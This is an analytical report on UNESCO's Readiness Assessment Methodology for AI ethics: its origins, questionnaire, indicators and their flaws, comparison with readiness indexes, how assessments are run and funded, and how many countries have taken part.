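# UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology for the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

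## Why UNESCO created the assessment and what it is for

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) consists of a questionnaire and a national consultation on artificial intelligence. Governments go through it with UNESCO to find out how prepared they are to carry out the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a standard UNESCO's Member States adopted in November 2021. The questions cover five dimensions: law and regulation, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Each assessment should end in a public country report, with a roadmap of the laws, institutions and training the country still needs.

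Nearly every state is a member of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization. In November 2019, its members' assembly, the General Conference, asked the Director-General to prepare a global standard on the ethics of AI. Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first draft in 2020, and government delegates negotiated the text online in April and June 2021. About 300 people took part, representing 102 Member States and 49 observers, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The United States, which was not a member at the time, was one of the observers. The General Conference adopted the text by acclamation, without a counted vote, on 23 November 2021 (UNESCO, 2023).

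The Recommendation sets out four values (human rights and dignity come first), ten principles such as transparency and human oversight, and eleven areas of policy action, including data, gender, education and health. It is not binding. In the preamble to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the published text of the RAM, obscures this by saying that 193 Member States "signed" the Recommendation, as if it were a treaty. When journalists asked about its non-binding status at the time, UNESCO officials answered that states realise the world "needs" the agreement and that it was a step in the right direction, Inter Press Service reported. That reply did not explain how a government gets from a voluntary text to actual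 laws and institutions, which the RAM is meant to help governments do.

### Paragraph 49 and the idea of readiness

UNESCO created the RAM to fulfil a commitment it made in paragraph 49 of the Recommendation. There it recognises that states "will be at different stages of readiness" to implement the text, and undertakes to develop a methodology to help "interested Member States" identify where they are. It lists nine respects in which states differ: scientific, technological, economic, educational, legal, regulatory, infrastructural, societal and cultural. The RAM groups these into five dimensions, four of which combine two respects each, while the economic dimension stands alone.

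In the foreword to the RAM, Gabriela Ramos, then the Assistant Director-General responsible for the social and human sciences, argues that governments have to regulate AI because companies have so far largely regulated themselves, which she considers insufficient. She reasons that governments differ greatly in their institutions and capacities, so they need different advice, and UNESCO has to know where each one stands before it can help. This last step is the most open to doubt, because an adviser could notice that a country has no data protection law without a survey that covers everything from electricity supply to AI patents. UNESCO answers, in its guidance for the teams that fill in the questionnaire, that the same gap can come from a lack of money, a lack of capacity or a political obstacle, and that each calls for a different institutional response. This is a fair reason to ask why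 a law is missing, but it less clearly justifies the rest of the survey.

Readiness is the extent to which a state has the laws, institutions, skills, data and infrastructure to carry out the Recommendation at a given moment. The Readiness Assessment Methodology calls it "a dynamic status" and refers to a country's position at "specific moments" along a trajectory. Readiness can rise when a state passes a new law, and presumably fall when a new technology appears that existing law does not cover. A country report therefore describes readiness only at the time of the assessment. UNESCO describes the process as cyclical, in that a state may return for a second assessment and track its progress against its roadmap. But UNESCO sets no interval between assessments, and it is up to the state to initiate another.

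UNESCO is also somewhat inconsistent about what a country is supposed to be ready for. In paragraph 49, it is implementing the Recommendation. In the RAM, it is implementing AI "ethically and responsibly", and the economic dimension also measures the size and strength of the domestic AI industry. A strong industry and good rules don't always go together. A country with almost no AI companies, for example, might have excellent rules for the systems it imports. UNESCO justifies the economic questions by saying that a country needs a local industry to develop AI suited to its own needs and conditions. That is a reason to care about industry, but it concerns the capacity to produce AI more than the capacity to govern it.

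The broad conception has nevertheless found recent support. In November 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, a United Nations body, issued a brief on national AI capacity, which the UN Innovation Network summarises in its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. According to the panel, computing power, models and the number of trained people are only part of a country's AI capacity, which also depends on expertise and relevant data. Because the panel examined what countries need to benefit from AI, its findings support a wide questionnaire but do not establish which questions bear on ethics.

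### From zero draft to launch

The UNESCO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, began with desk research to turn the dimensions named in paragraph 49 into indicators, each a single question or statistic. It then wrote a "zero draft". A High-Level Expert Group of more than 20 people, acting in their individual capacity, split into five sub-groups, each of which reviewed one dimension in detail. Ramos described the group as regionally balanced and drawn from many disciplines. The Secretariat revised the draft based on the experts' comments.

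ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10*, a session page for a 2022 United Nations forum on the information society, describes the RAM as still under development. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, just over a year after receiving the mandate. The launch took place at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which the Czech government hosted during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. GoodAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an account by a participating company, describes the event as the first international ministerial meeting since the adoption of the Recommendation. UNESCO published the text in 2023. The experts' comments had shaped the questionnaire before the launch, but piloting continued afterwards, as Ramos wrote in the 2023 brochure that "we are piloting the tools".

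The problem that the RAM was supposed to ease has continued. The programme of the forum's fourth meeting, in Riyadh in September 2026, again included how to turn ethical principles into practice. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reports that UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told delegates that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI.

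### Stated purposes, and the refusal to rank

The assessment is meant to show a government where its laws, institutions and skills fall short, and which changes a national AI strategy would require. UNESCO also uses the findings to decide what training and advice to offer in that country. It hopes the evidence will encourage governments to act, since a minister who sees a documented gap may fund work to close it, and a statistical office that cannot answer a question may start to collect the data. The results are published on a public website, the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory, so that countries can learn from one another.

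Ramos promised "comparative information for countries to learn from each other". UNESCO is more cautious in the main text of the RAM, where it writes that comparison between countries "might be envisaged" on specific topics and for mutual learning, but that the aim "is not to rank countries against each other".

UNESCO declines to rank countries, but RAM results can still be used to compare them. Officials drafting rules on the public purchase of AI may want to see how a neighbouring country wrote its own, and the RAM's written answers suit that purpose better than a ranking would. Many of the RAM's numbers are figures per head of population, often from international databases, and such figures are mainly used to compare countries of different sizes. One indicator is the country's rank for data science in the Global Skills Report of Coursera, an online course company. According to Malta's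 digital authority, MDIA, UNESCO's Observatory also offers country profiles next to global statistics on matters such as private investment and patent applications. Readers could use these figures to start compiling a ranking themselves.

The assessment would be a poor basis for a table comparing countries, however. UNESCO accepts that a team may be unable to answer every question, and lets it use local data "even if not fully comparable" where an international source does not cover the country. This does little harm in a diagnosis, because a government can learn from an approximate figure about itself, but the same figure is misleading when listed alongside those of forty other countries.

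The main difference between the RAM and a readiness index is that the RAM does not combine its answers into a total score. A readiness index ranks countries by a numerical score for AI preparedness; the consultancy Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund both produce one. The makers of an index have to decide how much each indicator counts and then combine them. UNESCO's guidance for the RAM contains no weights and no formula for a total. UNESCO itself distinguishes the RAM by its mixture of qualitative and quantitative indicators, and acknowledges that some of the numbers come from existing databases and indexes. The mixture is useful, but it would do little to distinguish the RAM from an index if a scorer converted the written answers into points.

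UNESCO says it does not rank countries because it wants to encourage dialogue and the exchange of good practice. Differences between countries could be another argument against ranking. In an announcement carried by ITEdgeNews (2023), Ramos said that no single approach to implementing the Recommendation fits every country, since countries have different "societal preferences, risk thresholds and innovation landscapes". Ramos was not speaking of rankings, but if the remark is right, a single scale would partly measure how closely a country resembles whoever designed the scale. UNESCO probably has a practical reason too, since the RAM depends on governments volunteering and sharing their records, and a government that expects to come last has little reason to do either. By not ranking countries, UNESCO gives up much of the pressure that a published ranking can exert and chooses a gentler way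 to present evidence that it wants to prompt governments to invest.

### The companion tool for single AI systems

Paragraph 49 also committed UNESCO to a second instrument, the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), which examines a single AI system, while the RAM examines a country. UNESCO planned both tools because, as it explained in a flyer before either was available, regulating every aspect of AI would stifle innovation, and risks may appear at any stage in a system's life.

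The flyer presented the EIA as a tool for developers. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI for the state, because public purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. The official first describes the system and checks that it will not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out. The official must also show that using AI is proportionate to the aim, and then answer questions on each of the Recommendation's principles about what safeguards exist and whom the system might benefit or harm. In one of UNESCO's examples, a team wants an image-recognition system built on the team's own database of pictures. An EIA would examine the quality of those pictures and the bias they might introduce, while a RAM in the same country would examine that country's procurement laws and policies in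 general.

UNESCO has not always distinguished the RAM from the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA). In an announcement that ITEdgeNews carried, it stated that the RAM also indicates whether a country's AI systems align with the Recommendation. The RAM is a questionnaire about laws, budgets, graduates and bandwidth, so it cannot establish this for any particular system. It can prepare a country for the EIA, which UNESCO plans to present at the workshop that concludes a national assessment so that the country can discuss whether to adopt it.

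### What states have agreed to

Paragraphs 131 to 134 of the Recommendation, on monitoring and evaluation, ask states to "credibly and transparently monitor and evaluate" their policies on AI ethics, using quantitative and qualitative evidence and in line with their own conditions and constitutions. Vulnerable people should take part in the process. States "may wish to consider" an ethics commission, an observatory or a similar mechanism. UNESCO can contribute the RAM, the EIA and a methodology for evaluating how effective and efficient AI ethics policies are, before and after they take effect. By listing this methodology separately, the Recommendation distinguishes assessing where a country stands from evaluating whether its policies work. A country report that records a new national AI strategy is therefore not yet evidence that the strategy has achieved anything.

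No state has to undergo a RAM. The negotiating record makes this fairly clear, mainly because Russia's delegation pressed the issue. In June 2021 it asked that both the RAM and the EIA be available only "upon request", and objected that the monitoring chapter put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's business. The chairperson would not admit new amendments at that stage but had the concern noted in the report. Many other delegations disagreed with Russia on the substance. They also pointed out that the word "interested", already added to paragraph 49, made it sufficiently clear that UNESCO would work only with willing states. UNESCO records that the meeting did accept Russia's phrase "on a voluntary basis", although several delegations thought this was obvious.

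"Interested" is a slightly weaker condition than "upon request", because UNESCO can make the first approach. The RAM's outline for UNESCO field offices allows candidate countries to be identified through UNESCO's own consultations as well as from requests. UNESCO still needs a country's consent to get far, since the plan relies on high-level political support and on ministries handing over information.

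Audrey Azoulay, the Director-General when the Recommendation passed, said UNESCO would ask states to "report regularly on their progress and practices" (Beijing Normal University, *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*, 2021). But a government can presumably answer such a request without having an assessment. The countries with a RAM report are therefore the ones whose governments agreed to it, and they may be more interested in AI policy, or more eager for UNESCO's help, than those that did not.

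## What the questionnaire asks and how well it measures readiness

An assessment begins with five general questions, which the team answers in words. UNESCO asks whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation, such as through a national AI ethics commission, which sectors it has chosen for regulation or guidance, which ministries are in charge of AI, and what makes AI policy difficult in that country. It also asks whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. This last question is probably the hardest to answer, because a government can only tell people about such systems if it knows which of its agencies use them.

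### The five dimensions

Almost every question in the legal dimension requires a written answer. The team reports whether the country has a data protection law and whether that law lets people delete their data, whether public bodies need special approval before they buy an AI system, and whether a court or regulator can demand information about a system's inner workings. The only two numerical answers are scores for cybersecurity and open data.

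The social and cultural dimension reflects UNESCO's concern that very homogeneous teams may build systems that amplify existing bias. The indicators include the gap in internet use between men and women, and whether enough online material exists to train AI systems in the country's official and indigenous languages. Another question is whether environmental policy accounts for AI's demands on energy, land and water.

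For science and education, the team looks up spending on research and development as a share of GDP. It also counts the country's papers at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and divides the total by population. A written question covers whether schools and universities teach the ethics of AI alongside its technical side.

The economic dimension consists almost entirely of statistics, such as the share of job advertisements that require AI skills and high-tech exports as a share of trade. Its one qualitative indicator is whether the country has a strategy for AI's effects on jobs. The technological dimension is also mostly numerical, and includes the share of people with electricity, the share with at least 3G mobile coverage and the distance in kilometres to the closest data centre, though UNESCO does not say from which point in the country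 to measure. One of its few written questions is whether the country takes part in setting international standards for AI.

The RAM mixes words and numbers unevenly, though UNESCO presents this mixture as the method's distinguishing feature. It describes a country's laws in words and its economy in figures much like those in an index.

### A written question: the national AI strategy

The most detailed question on AI policy is whether the country has a national AI strategy. A country without one can instead describe laws that affect AI indirectly, such as a privacy or anti-discrimination law. A country with one answers ten follow-up questions. Three are about content: whether the strategy has an ethical component, whether it refers to AI's impacts on human rights, and whether it requires an impact assessment before AI is used in certain domains. Two are about who wrote it: whether the team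 was diverse and whether it consulted academics, business and civil society. Four are about whether the strategy has what it needs to be carried out: a detailed implementation plan, a body to lead the work, a budget, and provisions for monitoring and evaluation. The remaining question is whether anyone has assessed how effective the strategy is.

Suppose two countries have each published a strategy. One wrote a long chapter on ethics after a public consultation, but put nobody in charge of the strategy and gave it no budget. The other wrote two paragraphs on ethics and funded an office that reports every year. A checklist that counts strategies would treat them alike, but the follow-up questions show that the first country needs an office and a budget, while the second needs better rules for its office to apply. This detail is useful to an adviser and is the best argument for the RAM's format.

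The follow-up questions reveal less about whether a strategy works. A budget and a responsible office make success possible but do not guarantee it. Only the efficacy question concerns results, and a "yes" shows just that someone evaluated the strategy. UNESCO asks the team to elaborate and supply a link, so a good team will report the findings, although the question does not require it. A "no" is also ambiguous, since the strategy may be too new to evaluate, or the government may lack money for evaluations or not want to see the result.

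UNESCO repeats the efficacy question more than twenty times, for policies from data protection to digital health. It expects the legal dimension to help monitor "the existence and effectiveness of laws", but the questions cannot do all of that by themselves. Other assessments have narrower aims. The methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) states that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their objectives. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for scoring national AI policies only on what they provide on paper.

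### A numerical question: Kaggle grandmasters

One of the RAM's measures of AI talent is the number of Kaggle grandmasters per capita. Kaggle is a website where data scientists compete to build accurate models, and grandmaster is its highest title. By this indicator, a country of 500,000 people with one grandmaster (two per million) would have twice as much talent as a country of 100 million with 100 grandmasters (one per million).

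If the small country's grandmaster emigrates, its figure drops from two to zero, whereas losing one would take the large country only from 1.00 to 0.99. These figures are correct but don't help a government much, because the large country has a hundred people who could train others or advise a ministry, and the small one has a single person who may be unavailable. Figures per head work well for things that most people might have, such as a phone subscription, but badly for rare ones. UNESCO also uses them for AI ethics conferences and research centres, so a small state could rank first in the world by hosting one conference. Reporting the plain count next to the rate would solve most of this, but success in modelling competitions still wouldn't be evidence of readiness for an ethics standard.

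### No total score, and no rule for blanks

The RAM's text does not contain the "scale of preparedness" on which UNESCO says it helps countries see where they stand. It has no total score and sets no threshold above which a country counts as ready, in any dimension or overall. It also gives no guidance on whether, for example, slow broadband matters more than missing procurement rules, so the people who write the country report have to decide.

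An index fixes in advance how much each gap counts. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) weights its five dimensions equally and deducts points from a country's final score for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Equal weights are fairly arbitrary, but anyone can see them and object, whereas a consultant's judgement about which gaps are most urgent is harder to check. But a total can hide a serious weakness, as Prabhakar and colleagues warn about their own scores. Without a total, good bandwidth can't offset a missing data protection law.

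The treatment of missing answers is a bigger problem. UNESCO lets teams skip questions as long as they have enough information to cover every category, but some topics have very few indicators. AI talent has two, so a team that cannot count the country's AI researchers has only the number of grandmasters. UNESCO's guidance also gives no rule for distinguishing a policy that does not exist from one that the team could not find. Prabhakar and colleagues do distinguish them. They give a policy the lowest score only if a documented search supports the conclusion that it is absent, and otherwise mark the item "not scorable". The RAM could adopt this distinction without adopting scores. The distinction also affects the advice, because a country may need to write a policy it lacks but needs to publish one that nobody can find.

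### Outside datasets and a mistaken industry code

UNESCO plans to fill in many of the technical figures itself from existing databases and let each country update them. This saves effort, especially where the statistical office is small, but it makes the quality of the RAM depend on those databases. The only number under data protection and privacy is a cybersecurity score from Comparitech, a website that reviews security software for consumers. It is an odd choice because a country can be well defended against hackers and still let companies do what they like with personal data. The "AI talent concentration" indicator is the share of a country's LinkedIn members who have AI skills or jobs. Where few people use LinkedIn, it describes a small and probably well-paid minority.

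Several of the sources are also old. UNESCO refers teams to the 2018 round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, for the difference between girls' and boys' science results. The figures on women among science and engineering graduates come from a 2021 World Economic Forum report. UNESCO suggests measuring public trust in AI and technology with surveys from 2020 and 2022, all published before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Countries are allowed to update the information, so a team working in 2026 can look for newer editions. If it doesn't, it could report attitudes to AI from before most people had used a chatbot.

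The economic dimension gives the wrong definition for an industry code. One indicator measures companies' spending on AI services as a share of intermediate consumption, meaning the goods and services that businesses use up in production. UNESCO ties this to industry code 62, which a footnote defines as security and commodity brokers. Two indicators later, code 62.0 means computer programming and consultancy. The number refers to brokers in an older American classification system and to programming in the international one. A team that follows the footnote will look up the wrong industry, and a reader who sees only the resulting percentage won't know. The link for AI patents is also wrong, since its address is for an OECD chart of AI publications.

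These errors are easy to correct and don't affect the written questions about law, but they suggest that UNESCO's experts gave the numbers less attention than the rest of the questionnaire.

### Generative AI and the missing revision

UNESCO launched the RAM thirteen days after ChatGPT came out, which probably explains why no question mentions generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. UNESCO did not add one to the text it published in 2023. But it does ask about disinformation, effects on jobs, AI's energy use and the availability of training data in local languages, all of which matter for chatbots. Prabhakar and colleagues reasonably point out that a law can cover a technology without naming it, and the same is true of a questionnaire.

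But the RAM is meant to find gaps, and a team is less likely to notice a gap that no question asks about. Prabhakar and colleagues describe several recent rules that additional questions might cover. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and Singapore issued guidance in January 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. If China or Singapore went through a RAM, the team could report these rules under the general question about AI regulation, but a country without such rules could answer every question in full and never learn that it lacked them.

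Readiness has also become harder to assess because people and offices started using AI before their governments were ready. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs its own national assessments, called AI Landscape Assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of them to examine what readiness means once adoption is under way. The RAM's question about whether governments tell people when AI makes decisions about them fits this situation well, but its counts of patents and graduates provide little information about how officials already use AI.

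UNESCO does not appear to have published a revised questionnaire, but it seems to plan one. In a submission to a United Nations commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) lists "refining the methodology" among the tasks of a project funded by the Patrick McGovern Foundation. The project is also meant to produce a synthesis of the completed assessments, which would be a good basis for revision because it could show which questions teams regularly fail to answer. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, has moved faster on its own readiness framework. It began work in 2024 and issued a second report in January 2026, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework*.

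UNESCO has a reason to be slow to change the questionnaire, since a new one would make it harder for a country to compare a second assessment with its first. It could avoid this problem by keeping the existing questions and adding a short supplement.

### Would a readiness index do better?

The indexes also have a serious problem, as they often disagree with each other. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five prominent ones, from Oxford Insights, the IMF, Tortoise Media, Stanford University and the OECD. Estonia, for example, came 5th in the IMF's index and 32nd in Tortoise's. The average correlation between pairs of indexes was 47%, where 100% would mean that their scores rose and fell exactly together and zero would mean that they were unrelated. Adding two indexes of AI governance lowered the average to 33%.

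The averages somewhat overstate how much the indexes differ. The Oxford Insights and IMF indexes, which both give weight to capable institutions, had a correlation of 93%. Tortoise's index and the OECD's had a correlation of 5%, but the OECD's measures digital transformation in general rather than AI specifically. Levy Yeyati also acknowledges that the indexes cover different countries and years and use different kinds of data. Still, the average correlation was only 58% when he compared just the parts of six indexes that deal with innovation and research, so the indexes differ even when they measure roughly the same thing.

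None of this tests the RAM, which has no score to correlate with anything, but part of Levy Yeyati's explanation also applies to it. He blames unclear definitions, gaps in the data, slow updates, a single standard for very different countries, and the incentive for governments to "invest for the index".

Three of these criticisms apply to the RAM. UNESCO is unclear about whether a country should be ready for the Recommendation or for AI in general. It has not published an update to the questionnaire since 2023, while the indexes at least appear in new editions. And the RAM's counts of patents, publications and code contributions miss the same things as an index does. Levy Yeyati argues that Uruguay scores only modestly in the indexes, despite excellent digital public services, because the indexes give too much weight to research papers and patents. A RAM would collect the same low figures,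 although the report could explain what they miss.

Applying one standard to every country is less of a problem with the RAM, because all countries get the same questions but none loses points for an answer that reflects its circumstances. Governments should also have less incentive to invest for the sake of a ranking, since UNESCO does not rank countries. Levy Yeyati reports anecdotal evidence that some Latin American governments have published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible in the indexes, even with negligible budgets to carry them out. The RAM's question about budgets would expose such a strategy if the team answered it honestly.

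The best evidence for a qualitative approach comes from Africa. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared its findings on Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola with existing assessments. Stanford's 2021 AI Index listed only Kenya and Tunisia as African countries that had announced AI strategies, although Mauritius had published one in 2018 and Egypt in 2019. Stanford corrected this in 2023. The paper examined the Oxford Insights index more closely because it covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members, more than any other. But one of the index's indicators relied on the Global Data Barometer, an open data survey that included only 23 African states, and countries with no data received a zero.

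The RAM refers teams to the same Global Data Barometer for several of its questions on data policy. But when the Barometer has no entry, teams leave the question blank or answer it locally, which is much better than recording a zero. The treatment of missing data is the clearest example of a criticism that applies to an index but not to the RAM.

Diallo and colleagues also argue that the index was wrong about some countries it did cover. Mauritius ranked highest in Africa, but its data protection rules were weaker than its data score implied. Kenya received a low score for government even though, in their view, its government had worked hard to create good conditions for AI. They recommend qualitative assessments that review a country's laws and strategies in context, which is close to what the RAM does. But their study did not test the RAM, and they judged Kenya partly by its national strategy,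 which is weak evidence of results.

A descriptive tool also makes countries harder to compare. Levy Yeyati calls the RAM an important attempt to address what the indexes miss in developing countries, but adds that the more local detail an assessment captures, the harder it is to keep consistent between countries. Prabhakar and colleagues class the RAM as "a diagnostic country process" rather than a fixed rubric for comparing policies. They argue that such comparisons need a fixed list of documents with a cutoff date, a description of what each score means, and a cited provision for every judgement. The RAM asks for the names of laws and links to them, but otherwise meets none of these requirements.

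This description is fair, but it isn't much of an objection to a diagnostic tool. They also want at least two evaluators to score the same policies separately, so that readers can see how much the result depends on who did the work. That requirement should worry UNESCO, because its instructions for the RAM include no such check. A diagnosis needs one as much as a ranking does, since a government that gets different lists of gaps from different consultants cannot rely on any of them. UNESCO could run a check fairly cheaply by having two teams independently answer the legal questions for the same country.

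## How an assessment is run, who pays, and how it spread

UNESCO sets out the procedure for its field offices in an annex to the RAM. It calls the procedure an example that each country can adapt, and several steps depend on the budget. Two countries can therefore complete an assessment after doing quite different amounts of work.

### From first contact to published report

Once a country has agreed to take part, UNESCO's staff seek high-level political support, so that ministries will cooperate with the people who gather the answers. At the same time, they set up a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally the team includes a UNESCO specialist from the region, a member of the country's National Commission for UNESCO (the body that links a government to the organisation), and an official from the ministry in charge of AI. It also includes people from other ministries, such as education, science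 and communications, and from academia, civil society and business. UNESCO would like the academics to come from law, public policy, economics and computer science.

An implementing partner, usually a local consultant or research organisation, coordinates the team's members and combines their answers. If money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. A staff member at UNESCO's headquarters helps, and an international expert in AI ethics can join if the team needs one.

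The public part begins with a launch event, where politicians declare their support, UNESCO trains the team to use the questionnaire, and the participants agree on a plan with milestones. In Ukraine, UNESCO and the consultancy PMCG held the launch in Kyiv for senior officials and people working on AI and digital policy, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. More recently, UNESCO's Almaty office launched the assessment in Kazakhstan with the National Commission and ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (May 2026).

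Around the middle of the process, the team may hold a workshop to discuss which answers are still missing. If some data has been hard to obtain, UNESCO suggests going back to the project's high-level supporters at this point. A wider group then comments on a draft report at a concluding workshop. The final version goes to the country's main stakeholders and onto UNESCO's Observatory, together with a roadmap that UNESCO designs in consultation with the government.

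The annex sets no deadline for these steps. UNESCO reported that the work took about a year in Chile, one of the first countries to go through them, and included a consultation with more than 300 AI experts, civil society representatives and members of the public. The annex does not call for a consultation of that size.

UNESCO keeps the documents from each assessment in case the country repeats it. UNESCO's November 2025 account of the programme mentions "follow-ups" to completed assessments but no country that has repeated one. Few countries would have been due for a second assessment by then, but until some have had one, nobody can use the RAM to show that a country's readiness has improved.

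### How independent is the assessor?

The main text of the RAM assigns the assessment to an "independent" consultant or research organisation, with the National Stakeholder Team in support. In the annex, the team leads the assessment and the consultant coordinates the team. This difference matters because the ministry in charge of AI has a seat on the team. If the team leads, the ministry helps decide what the report says about its own work, rather than only giving information to an outside assessor.

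UNESCO's instructions don't specify which of these should happen, who hires the consultant, or who decides when the consultant and the officials disagree. They also contain no rule on conflicts of interest.

Foresight Consulting (2024), the implementing partner in Chile, describes working with the science ministry both to gather information for the RAM and to develop ideas for updating the national AI policy. The firm was therefore collecting evidence about a policy while advising on its revision. This is efficient, and it doesn't show that the firm softened any finding, but a consultant who hopes a ministry will take its advice has a reason to be gentle about the ministry's record.

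India is a more worrying case. UNESCO (2026) developed the Indian report with the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, and the law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner. While the assessment was still under way, the programme's head, Abhishek Singh, said it was meant to promote a pro-innovation approach with light-touch regulation, according to the Indian outlet The Mainstream. An assessment ought to help the government decide how strictly to regulate AI, and Singh appeared to give the answer in advance. He may only have been describing the government's general policy, and his remark is not evidence that officials altered the findings. But it makes it harder for readers to know whether a recommendation for light regulation would come from the evidence or from the government.

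The roadmap gives governments even more influence. UNESCO wants it to suggest a path that "reflects the priorities of the country", which in practice are likely to be those of the government UNESCO consults. If an assessment found that the police use facial recognition without any legal basis and that schools lack computers, a government could accept both findings and still ask for a roadmap mostly about computers.

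One convincing reason to involve officials anyway is that they hold much of the information, such as budgets and draft laws, and a consultant without their help would have to leave more questions blank. It is also plausible that officials are more likely to carry out a plan they helped write. This is hard to test, because a government will also appear to follow advice if it made sure the advice matched what it already intended to do.

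Neither argument requires officials to have a say over the findings. Ministries could supply the data and the consultant could publish the conclusions under its own name, with the government's reply printed alongside. The concluding workshop lets outsiders object to a draft, but UNESCO doesn't require the team to publish or respond to the objections.

UNESCO also points to the open publication of reports and to "global peer review" at its 2025 Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. It gives no details of this review. It says the forum's session on readiness assessments "showcased" countries' experiences, which does not mean that anyone checked their answers.

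AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network that UNESCO launched in February 2024, might be a better source of outside checks. Its members advise governments on request about implementing the Recommendation, mainly using the RAM and the EIA, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024). By November 2025 it had more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. UNESCO plans to let them carry out parts of an assessment, so a member from abroad could act as the second evaluator that the RAM lacks. However, the network's current role is to support governments, and its members include serving officials as well as academics and consultants.

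### Who pays

Three funders account for most of the assessments that UNESCO described in November 2025:

| Funder | Countries in each stage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 4 pilots, then 5, then 6 | 15 |
| Government of Japan | 6 pilots, then 12, then 6 | 24 |
| European Commission | 18 | 18 |
| All three | | 57 |

The McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, paid for the pilots in Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco, and later supported India's assessment.

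Japan's funding went to Africa and to small island developing states. *Cooperation with International Organizations (UNESCO,UNU)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists South Africa, Namibia, Mozambique and Zimbabwe among the countries in the project. According to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, Namibia's higher education minister told UNESCO's General Conference that the country was in the pilot.

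The ministry set out the original plan in a 2022 funding note, *ユネスコを通じたAIの倫理分野の支援* ("Support for AI ethics through UNESCO"). The budget was US$500,000 over 36 months from February 2022, split equally between Africa and the island states. UNESCO would spend a year developing its tools, test them in six countries in the second year, and expand to 12 in the third.

That is a small budget for so broad a survey. Split evenly across 18 assessments, it would come to about $28,000 each, and it also had to cover developing the tools. Unless Japan added funds later, the small budget probably explains why UNESCO lets one consultant serve several countries and treats the mid-term workshop as optional.

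A donor can also influence which countries take part. According to the note, UNESCO was to choose them in consultation with Japan, whereas the RAM's annex mentions only UNESCO's own consultations and requests from states. A country's place in the programme can therefore depend on a funder's interests as well as on its own government's wishes, though a donor that cares about small islands has good reason to want a say.

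The European Commission agreed in June 2023 to provide a much larger sum, €4 million, mainly to help the least developed countries write national legislation, according to GCED Clearinghouse (2023). The agreement also covered the expert network, an annual Global Forum and a toolkit on AI for people who work in the courts. UNESCO later described an 18-country Commission project that also includes the network, so this is apparently the same project. The €4 million comes to at most about €222,000 per country, but it also has to pay for the other activities and for trials of the EIA.

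The total of 57 assumes that no country is counted twice. This is not certain, because Japan's plan seems to describe an expansion to 12 countries in all, perhaps including the first six, while UNESCO writes of "a further 12". If the original six are among the 12, the total falls to 51. UNESCO counted more than 70 countries in the same document, so at least 14 must have been paid for in some other way.

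### How many countries have finished?

UNESCO's country totals have grown, but they don't all measure the same thing. In October 2023, UNESCO was assisting "over fifty countries" in applying the Recommendation, according to *Designing Institutional Frameworks for the Ethical Governance of AI in the Netherlands* (2023), a page from RDI, the Dutch authority for digital infrastructure. UNESCO gave the same figure for its "ongoing work" when it launched Chile's report. By November 2025, UNESCO wrote that over 70 countries were implementing the RAM itself.

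In The Mainstream's article on India, apparently from 2025, UNESCO's Eunsong Kim said that ten countries had completed their assessment reports and 72 others were still working on theirs. About one in eight of those 82 countries had therefore finished.

Some of the delay is because many countries started late. Malawi's assessment, for example, is part of a regional initiative for six Southern African countries that began in 2025, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem*. But if 50 countries had been filling in the questionnaire in 2023 and had worked as fast as Chile, far more than ten would have finished by 2025. Either the figure of 50 included countries that had not properly started, or most assessments take much longer than Chile's did. UNESCO could resolve this by publishing each country's start date and current stage.

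UNESCO says its advice on the African Union's AI strategy draws on 28 assessments in African countries. If only ten countries worldwide had finished by about that time, most of the 28 were probably incomplete. An unfinished assessment can still contain useful information, but nobody outside the process can check advice based on it.

More reports have been published since Kim's count. India launched its report in February 2026, and Kazakhstan's launch three months later shows that new countries are still joining.

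### UNDP's parallel assessment

UNDP introduced its AI Landscape Assessment (AILA) in 2024. UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment* describes three pillars: the country's conditions for AI, such as data, skills and infrastructure; the government's own use of AI; and regulation and ethics. In Mongolia, UNDP planned to combine desk research and public data with surveys and workshops, which is close to how a RAM works.

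Both tools cover laws, skills, data and infrastructure, involve business, academics and civil society, and produce recommendations that a government can use for a national AI strategy. A country that went through both would probably need some of the same officials to answer similar questions twice.

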